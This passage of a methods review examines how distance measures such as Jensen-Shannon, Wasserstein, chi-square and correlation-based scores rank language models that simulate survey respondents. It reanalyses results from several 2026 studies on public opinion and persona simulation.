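*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* reports "a markedly different ranking" when it replaces Jensen-Shannon with a score based on chi-square divergence. The study asked six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, to reproduce the answers of 20 security practitioners to a survey about sorting real alarms from false ones. Each model's percentages were nearly the same across ten runs, so chance variation in its answers can't explain the change.

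The study attributes it to the models giving too much probability to rare answers. Suppose 1% of people choose one of two options and a model gives it 6%. Subtracting the base-2 Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.015, from one gives a score of 0.985. The chi-square divergence, with the human shares as divisors, is 0.253, which the study's formula, 1/(1 + χ²), converts to a score of 0.80. Two models that differ mainly in how they treat rare answers could therefore have almost identical Jensen-Shannon scores but very different chi-square scores.

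With only 20 practitioners, however, the share of people who choose a rare answer is uncertain. If one person chose an option, its share is 5%. A second person choosing it would double that share and halve the weight on the model's error for that option. If nobody chose it, the chi-square divergence is infinite for any model that gives it a nonzero probability. The new ranking may therefore depend partly on which rare answers happened to appear among these 20 people.

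### The same winner by a smaller margin

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a second and third measure to check their claim that their method predicts national opinion better than its rivals. They prompt a model to write several viewpoints for each of many demographic groups in a country, predict an answer distribution from each viewpoint and average the results. They tried several ways of weighting the groups, including equally and by population.

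They compared it with three alternatives. Direct prompting only names the country. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to consider different viewpoints before answering. Modular Pluralism averages the answers of models fine-tuned on texts from different communities. They tested four language models on GlobalOpinionQA and on VITAL, a subset of its questions about health and the environment.

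Their method beats all three alternatives in all eight combinations of language model and dataset on both Jensen-Shannon distance and normalised Wasserstein distance, but the size of its advantage can vary greatly depending on the measure. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on VITAL, where lower scores are better. The hybrid score in the last column uses Wasserstein distance for ordinal questions and Jensen-Shannon distance for nominal ones.

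| Method | Jensen-Shannon distance | Normalised Wasserstein distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic Pluralism, population weights | 0.3275 | 0.2750 | 0.2835 |
| Demographic Pluralism, equal weights | 0.3276 | 0.2753 | 0.2840 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.3574 | 0.2857 | 0.3065 |
| Direct prompting | 0.3645 | 0.2847 | 0.2988 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 0.3862 | 0.2754 | 0.3039 |

Chain-of-thought prompting is the worst method by Jensen-Shannon distance, 15% behind the equal-weight version of Demographic Pluralism. By Wasserstein distance, it is only 0.0001 behind. That difference is too small to be meaningful, given that the Jensen-Shannon distance for chain-of-thought prompting had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three repetitions of the test. Demographic Pluralism still comes first in the table, but the evidence that it beats chain-of-thought prompting here comes only from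 Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options.

The order of the three alternatives is different in each column. In Wu and colleagues' table, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distance put six pairs in opposite orders across the eight combinations. Five of the six involve only the alternatives, and four come from Mistral 7B. Wu and colleagues nevertheless say that changes in rank occur mainly between the two weightings of their own method.

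Wu and colleagues also ran a test in which some rival methods could learn from human answers to other questions. One was the fine-tuning method of Cao and colleagues. Another, Prompts to Proxies, learns how to weight a pool of simulated respondents so that their combined answers match a country's. Under all three measures, Demographic Pluralism did better than fine-tuning with three of the four language models and worse with the fourth, Mistral 7B. Here too, changing the measure changes the size of the lead but not which method is ahead. With Phi-3.5, Demographic Pluralism is 17% closer to people than Prompts to Proxies by Jensen-Shannon distance (0.267 against 0.320), but only 2% closer by Wasserstein distance (0.174 against 0.178).

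Some of these changes may come from how Wu and colleagues handled answers such as "don't know", rather than from the order of the options. They removed these answers and rescaled the remaining shares for Wasserstein distance, but they describe no such step for Jensen-Shannon distance. If they kept the answers for Jensen-Shannon distance, a method that gives too many of them would be penalized only on that measure.

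### Hybrid and composite scores

To calculate the hybrid score, Wu and colleagues automatically sort questions into ordinal and nominal by searching the options for words such as "strongly", "somewhat" and "often". This classifies 59.3% of GlobalOpinionQA and 55.4% of VITAL as ordinal. They calculate Jensen-Shannon distance with natural logarithms, so a nominal question can contribute at most 0.833, while an ordinal one can contribute up to 1.

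The hybrid measure's ranking doesn't have to fall between the rankings of the two measures it combines, as these results for Qwen3-14B in 19 countries show.

| Method | Jensen-Shannon distance | Normalised Wasserstein distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to Proxies | 0.290 | 0.169 | 0.278 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.315 | 0.190 | 0.245 |
| Fine-tuning (Cao and colleagues) | 0.320 | 0.236 | 0.272 |

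Prompts to Proxies is the best of the three on both separate measures and the worst on the hybrid. This can happen because the separate measures average over all questions, while the hybrid uses Wasserstein distance only on ordinal questions and Jensen-Shannon only on nominal ones. A method's good Jensen-Shannon scores on ordinal questions, or good Wasserstein scores on nominal questions, don't count toward the hybrid.

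A calculation error is also possible. With all four language models, the hybrid score of Prompts to Proxies is within 0.014 of its Jensen-Shannon distance. For every other method in this comparison, the hybrid score is at least 0.038 lower than the Jensen-Shannon distance. Publishing the ordinal and nominal averages separately would show which explanation is right.

A composite score instead averages two measures on every question. Merzlyakova and colleagues report Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and an equally weighted composite of the two. For models A and B from the earlier examples, the composite is 0.213 and 0.225, so A is slightly closer, but B would be closer if Wasserstein distance had less than about 43% of the weight. The composite therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two measures, because its ranking depends on the weights the researcher chooses.

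Equal weights don't give the two measures equal influence. When models answered in free text, Jensen-Shannon distance supplied roughly two-thirds of the composite. The ranking, though, depends on how much the models differ on each measure, so the measure that varies more from model to model will usually decide the order.

In a study designed to compare answer formats, Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the format reversed the ranking of the three models they tested. Mistral 7B was closest to the public when the models picked an option or answered in free text, and furthest when they rated their agreement with a statement about each option. Gemma 12B showed the opposite pattern. The researchers turned the ratings into shares by averaging them for each option and rescaling the averages to sum to 1. A model that mildly agreed with every statement would therefore get a nearly uniform distribution,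 which often scores well. They acknowledge that this conversion accounts for part of the better scores in the rating format.

Wasserstein distance and Jensen-Shannon distance responded to different parts of the experiment. Changing the order of the options or the length of the rating scale mainly affected how far along the scale the answers fell, which Wasserstein distance captures. Asking the models to explain their reasoning had more effect on Jensen-Shannon distance. A study that used only one measure could miss one of these effects.

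### When the scores cover different questions

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys on religion and society in 12 Asian countries and territories. It used Jensen-Shannon divergence, the Wasserstein similarity from OpinionQA and Hellinger distance. Hellinger distance is the square root of 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) and, like Jensen-Shannon divergence, ignores the order of the options. The table shows the results for three models, with the divergences for English prompts first and those for prompts in a local language second.

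| Model and place | Wasserstein similarity | Jensen-Shannon, English then local | Hellinger, English then local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Sri Lanka | 0.96 | 0.47, 0.32 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Taiwan | 0.95 | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea | 0.91 | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.48 |

Llama scores very well on Wasserstein similarity and very badly on the other two measures, the largest apparent disagreement in the six studies. The scores almost certainly describe different questions. A similarity of 0.95 means an average normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.05. On four-option questions, total variation could then average at most 0.15, and the Jensen-Shannon distance at most 0.39. A Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.88 would require questions with at least 17 options. The paper's text connects the high Wasserstein scores with questions that aren't about religion, whereas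 the comparison of languages uses questions about religion. Each model also represents a different place, so the table can't show how the measures rank models.

Comparing languages is more useful because it keeps the model and place the same. Answering in Sinhala instead of English cuts Gemma's Jensen-Shannon divergence by about a third but barely changes its Hellinger distance. Shankar and colleagues take this to mean that local languages improve the overlap between the distributions without correcting more fundamental errors. A simpler explanation is that Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves roughly like the square of Hellinger distance, so it gives more weight to large errors. If two questions have Hellinger distances of 0.2 and 0.8 in English and 0.5 each in Sinhala, the average stays at 0.5 while the average square falls from 0.34 to 0.25. The local language may have made the worst answers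 better and some of the others worse.

The study's main conclusion is that models represent public opinion less well on religion than on other subjects. The evidence is a drop in Wasserstein similarity, from 95.2% on other questions to 90.2% on religious ones for GPT-4o mini, and from 94.6% to 89.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shankar and colleagues describe the shifts in the other two measures as small. For GPT-4o mini, Jensen-Shannon divergence changes by −0.004 and Hellinger distance by +0.008. For Gemini, they fall by 0.018 and 0.019. If these figures compare religious questions with the rest, as the wording suggests, then by the two measures that ignore order, the models do about as well on religion as on other subjects, or even slightly better.

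The number of options could explain some of this, because each step counts for more on a short scale. If 20% of a model's answers are one step away from where they belong, the similarity is 95% on a five-option question and 90% on a three-option question. If the religious questions tend to have fewer options, the drop on religion could appear without any change in the share of misplaced answers. Comparing only questions with the same number of options would test this.

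### How often do the rankings agree?

Counting the pairs of models or methods that two measures put in the same or opposite order gives a rough idea of how much the rankings differ. The table does this for the three studies that published tables scoring several models or methods on the same questions. It compares Wasserstein distance with total variation for Grief-Albert and colleagues, and with Jensen-Shannon for the other two. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

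| Comparison | Pairs | Same order | Opposite order | Tied on one measure | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, answering as individuals | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, stating percentages | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cao and colleagues, before fine-tuning | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Cao and colleagues, after fine-tuning | 21 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
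| Wu and colleagues, all questions | 80 | 74 | 6 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Wu and colleagues, held-out questions | 40 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Wu and colleagues, held-out questions in 19 countries | 60 | 54 | 3 | 3 | 0.85 |

The figures for Wu and colleagues count pairs of methods that use the same language model, so they may overstate the agreement that comparing different language models would produce.

Measures are also more likely to agree on a ranking when the models differ widely, because almost any measure will rank a much better model higher. The total variation scores of the six models that answered as individuals range from 0.248 to 0.458. The Jensen-Shannon similarities of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models range only from 0.801 to 0.826, so changing the measure could much more easily reorder them.

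The length of the answer scales may also matter. Grief-Albert and colleagues used only four-option questions, while the World Values Survey also has ten-point scales. On longer scales, Wasserstein distance can differ more from measures that ignore order. This could help explain why the measures disagree more often about the models in Cao and colleagues' study, including some that are far apart on Jensen-Shannon similarity.

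None of the six studies systematically compares distance measures. Most use a second measure to check a result about something else. None evaluates models with KL divergence, and none reports both total variation and Jensen-Shannon for the same answers. Sakai's comparison of rankings is closer to a systematic test, but it isn't about survey answers. A similar test for survey answers would use all four measures to score the same stored answers from many models, and would report an interval for the difference between each pair of models.

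## What do measures taken one question at a time leave out?

All four measures together would still miss some errors, because each is calculated one question at a time. The scores don't depend on which answers come from the same person, and averaging them over questions can hide a few very large errors.

### The right shares in the wrong combinations

Suppose a survey asks whether the government should raise taxes and whether it should spend more on health care. Half the public says yes to both questions, and the other half says no to both. Model J answers them independently of each other. Model K always says yes to one and no to the other.

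| Taxes, health care | People | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Both models say yes to each question 50% of the time, so all four measures give them a distance of zero. If we treat the four combinations of answers as the options of one question, the total variation distance from the public is 0.50 for model J and 1 for model K. A politician who wants to know how many people want more spending without higher taxes would get 25% from J and 50% from K, but the true figure is zero.

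The error also affects any score that adds up several answers. If each yes counts as one point of support for bigger government, half the public score 0 and half score 2. Everyone simulated by model K scores 1, so the simulated scores don't show that the public is divided.

Matching the share of people who give each answer to each question puts tighter limits on how their answers combine when most people agree. If 95% of people say yes to each of two questions, between 90% and 95% must say yes to both. If 50% say yes to each, anywhere from 0 to 50% could say yes to both. Measures taken one question at a time therefore leave out most on the questions that divide people evenly.

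This kind of error occurs in real simulations. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the demographic profiles and party loyalties of respondents to three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among people. The researchers then adjusted the models' answers so that the share giving each answer to a question matched the share in a separate human sample. On one survey, the correlations were still 1.54 times the human level in one case and 2.43 times in another.

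### Does the same method win on shares and on correlations?

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model that better matches the share of a group choosing each answer also better matches the correlations between questions. They compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from 2024, answer the World Values Survey like a particular group. Persona prompting means instructing the model to answer as, for example, a person born and raised in Germany. OpinionGPT is a version of the same model fine-tuned on Reddit posts, with a separate add-on for each group. The ten groups were men, women, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. For each group, they collected 500 answers per question with each method.

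For eight of the ten groups, OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompting to the shares of people who gave each answer. With the groups pooled by gender, age, region and politics, its average distance was 0.198, against 0.219 for persona prompting.

For the second test, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 ordinal questions. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, first for people and then for each method. The correlation is positive if groups with a high average on one question also tend to have a high average on the other. To compare each method's correlations with people's, they used the correlation between the two sets, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and the root-mean-square error, which is the typical size of the differences. They then repeated the test with questions averaged into 12 topics.

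| Source of the correlations | Pattern, questions | Error, questions | Pattern, topics | Error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Human averages, shuffled among groups | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompting does better than OpinionGPT in three of the four comparisons, although it does worse on the shares. OpinionGPT has the smaller error on single questions. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate add-ons let its groups diverge, while persona prompting uses one model for every group.

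Neither method does well. The shuffled row makes the models look better than they are, because shuffling ten averages typically produces correlations of about 0.33 by chance. Allowing for that, the human correlations must typically have been about 0.78 in size. A method that produced no correlations would therefore have an error of about 0.78 on single questions, not much worse than the 0.638 and 0.679 in the table.

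This test also doesn't show which views the same people hold together. It uses only ten group averages per question, and the groups overlap, so a liberal German woman born in 1970 counts in four of them. If every group split evenly on taxes and on health care, the averages would be the same for every group, and the test could not tell model J from model K. Correlations between group averages can be much stronger than correlations between individuals' answers. The reversal is good evidence that better shares don't guarantee better correlations, but it comes from one small model and two methods.

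### Treating each conversation as a respondent

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, calculated correlations between individual answers instead. He asked four models 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and he treated each conversation as one respondent.

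He used three measures. The mean squared difference puts answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and squares the gap between the model's answer and the human average, so it ignores how people's answers are spread. The second measure was KL divergence. The third, his own self-correlation distance, takes three steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of questions across the human respondents.
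2. Do the same across the model's conversations.
3. Subtract one table of correlations from the other, square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root (the Frobenius norm of the difference).

The same norm, applied to a single table, measures how strongly the answers to different questions are correlated. It was 1.66 for Americans. The published figures must have been rescaled, since each question's perfect correlation with itself would alone bring the norm of a 143-question table to about 12. The paper doesn't explain how, so its figures can only be compared with one another.

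The table shows the results for the United States with English prompts. "Reasoning first" means the model justified each answer before giving a number.

| Model and prompt | Mean squared difference | KL divergence | Correlation norm | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | 0.022 | 0.26 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B, number only | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
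| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| EuroLLM 9B, number only | 0.059 | 0.72 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning first | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, number only | 0.073 | 2.99 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, number only | 0.074 | 1.27 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| EuroLLM 9B, reasoning first | 0.125 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 1.74 |

Mistral with reasoning ranks first on the two measures that compare answers one question at a time, but sixth of eight on self-correlation distance. Its mean squared difference from Americans is about the same as that between Germans and Czechs (0.024). But its self-correlation distance of 1.62 is far above the distances between countries, which range from 0.64 for Germany and China to 0.95 for the United States and Iran. Its answers to different questions are much more strongly correlated than people's are.

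A set-up's mean squared difference seems to be a poor guide to its self-correlation distance. Across languages and countries, the two measures have a correlation of −0.66 for Mistral and −0.37 for Llama, but 0.28 for EuroLLM and 0.12 for Qwen. Libovický describes a paradox in which the set-ups with the best averages often have the worst correlations, but this is true of Mistral and not of the models in general.

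The prompting method also changed the results. Asking for reasoning before the answer lowered the mean squared difference for three models and raised it for EuroLLM. It also made Mistral's self-correlation distance worse and Qwen's much better.

The method of choosing words mattered even more. The figures in the table come from sampling, which picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, so it gives the same answers every time. Greedy decoding produced a larger mean squared difference in all eight set-ups. For Mistral with reasoning, the figure rose from 0.022 to 0.188, four times the difference between Americans and Iranians, and the best of the eight set-ups became the second worst. The effect on KL divergence is harder to judge. When the public's distribution comes first in the formula, KL divergence should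 be infinite if the model repeats a single answer, because the public's other answers then have a probability of zero under the model. The paper doesn't explain how these zeros were handled.

### Weak correlations can score well

Self-correlation distance has its own fault, which is that two tables of small correlations can't be far apart. This is probably why it puts Germany closer to China (0.64) than to Britain (0.72). Answers to different questions are only loosely correlated within both Germany and China, whose tables have norms of 1.11 and 1.13.

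For the same reason, a model can do fairly well by having no correlations. Its distance from a country would be no more than that country's own norm, assuming Libovický scaled both figures in the same way. Germany's norm is 1.11, and five of the eight set-ups in English did worse than that.

Adding randomness can therefore improve the score of a model whose answers are too closely correlated. Suppose two yes-or-no questions that split people evenly have a correlation of 0.30 among people and 0.90 in a model. Replacing half of the model's answers with coin tosses would lower its correlation to about 0.225, much nearer the human figure. But each simulated person would then often give a different answer when asked the same question again.

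Bang and colleagues had data on people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Remedies such as a higher sampling temperature or a made-up life story brought Qwen's correlations closer to people's on that survey, with errors of 1.46 to 1.87, but its simulated respondents were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real ones. When the researchers made them answer consistently, the errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. For comparison, two samples of real people differed by 1.10. A correlation score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how consistently each simulated person answers.

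### Large errors hidden in an average

Averaging can hide large errors on individual questions, even when it doesn't matter how answers combine, and the problem grows with the length of the survey. OpinionGPT's average distance of 0.198 over 193 questions looks acceptably low, but an average that size could in principle include 38 questions on which the model is as wrong as possible.

Some of the errors behind such averages are easy to find. When Phi-3 answered as a liberal, it gave the same answer every time on 17 of the 193 questions, and OpinionGPT did so on 6. Pooling answers to different prompts can also hide errors, as it did with model G's label bias. Williams and colleagues reversed the order of the options for half the answers, which moved the models' average answer by about a fifth of the scale.

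A model can also be good at one kind of question and bad at another. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models' responses to brands and promotions with those of shoppers. Several models' brand choices varied across promotions much as people's did, with correlations above 0.85. But most models failed to reproduce how the likelihood of buying anything changed, and some got the pattern backwards.

One remedy is to square the distances before averaging and then take the square root. In the earlier example of two models that both average 0.80 over four questions, this leaves the consistent model at a distance of 0.20 but raises the one with a single very bad question to 0.306. A simpler remedy is to publish the distance for every question, or at least the average for each topic and the distance that the worst tenth of questions exceed. With small samples, though, a question may be among the worst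 only by chance.

### What joint measures require

Joint measures need each respondent's answers to several questions, which published percentages don't provide. For example, a researcher couldn't use GlobalOpinionQA to tell model J from model K.

Comparing whole combinations of answers also requires many respondents. Two four-option questions have 16 combinations, but ten have more than a million, so in any survey most combinations would have no respondents. Correlations avoid this by taking questions two at a time, but they require numbers for the options, and so a decision about how far apart the options are. Williams and colleagues had to leave out their 18 nominal questions, whose options have no order. Correlations also don't capture the share of respondents who choose each option, so a model could shift everyone's answers one step along the scale and still match the survey's correlations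 perfectly.

Correlations are noisy in small samples. With 100 respondents, two unrelated questions typically show a correlation of about ±0.10 by chance, and with 1,000, about ±0.03. Libovický found that the mean squared difference needs about 100 conversations to stabilize and KL divergence needs several hundred, while most earlier studies used between one and ten. If a model never varies its answer to a question, that question's correlation with any other is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

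A small human sample also limits how well any model can score. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-question survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. Their score measures how closely a model matches the share of employees choosing each answer, as well as correlations and other relationships between answers, and 1 is a perfect match. The best model scored 0.81, close to the 0.83 they got by comparing a fifth of the employees with the rest. However, the real answers of the 100 employees the models imitated scored 0.89 against the full sample. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies the shares and correlations in human data, scored 0.82 after being fitted to the other 163 employees' answers. Anyone with enough data to measure the relationships between answers may therefore be able to simulate them without a language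 model.

Finally, the model's answers must be linked. Most studies ask each question in a separate prompt, so only the description of the respondent connects the answers. Asking the questions in sequence, with the earlier answers included in the prompt, links them, but the order may then affect the result. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) examines this by comparing the joint answers from two question orders. A model given its earlier answers might also repeat the same number, which would look like a strongly held set of views.

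Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned two models on a European survey of values and an international survey of teachers, to answer either one question at a time or in sequence. Answering in sequence brought the internal consistency of related questions closer to people's in all 12 tests, but made the shares for single questions less accurate in 11. Jensen-Shannon divergence over whole combinations of answers fell in all six tests on the teacher survey and rose in all six on the values survey. The results can differ this way because a distance over combinations also counts errors in the single-question shares, so it can't show on its own whether a model gets the shares or the links between answers wrong.

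Huang and colleagues then combined the two approaches by generating complete questionnaires in sequence and reweighting them until each question's shares matched the predictions of the model trained on single questions. The combined method had the lowest divergence over combinations in all 12 tests. Training it requires complete questionnaires from real people, but perhaps not very many. With 1,000 respondents to the values survey, its divergence over combinations was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for training on single questions, and the error in the shares was the same.
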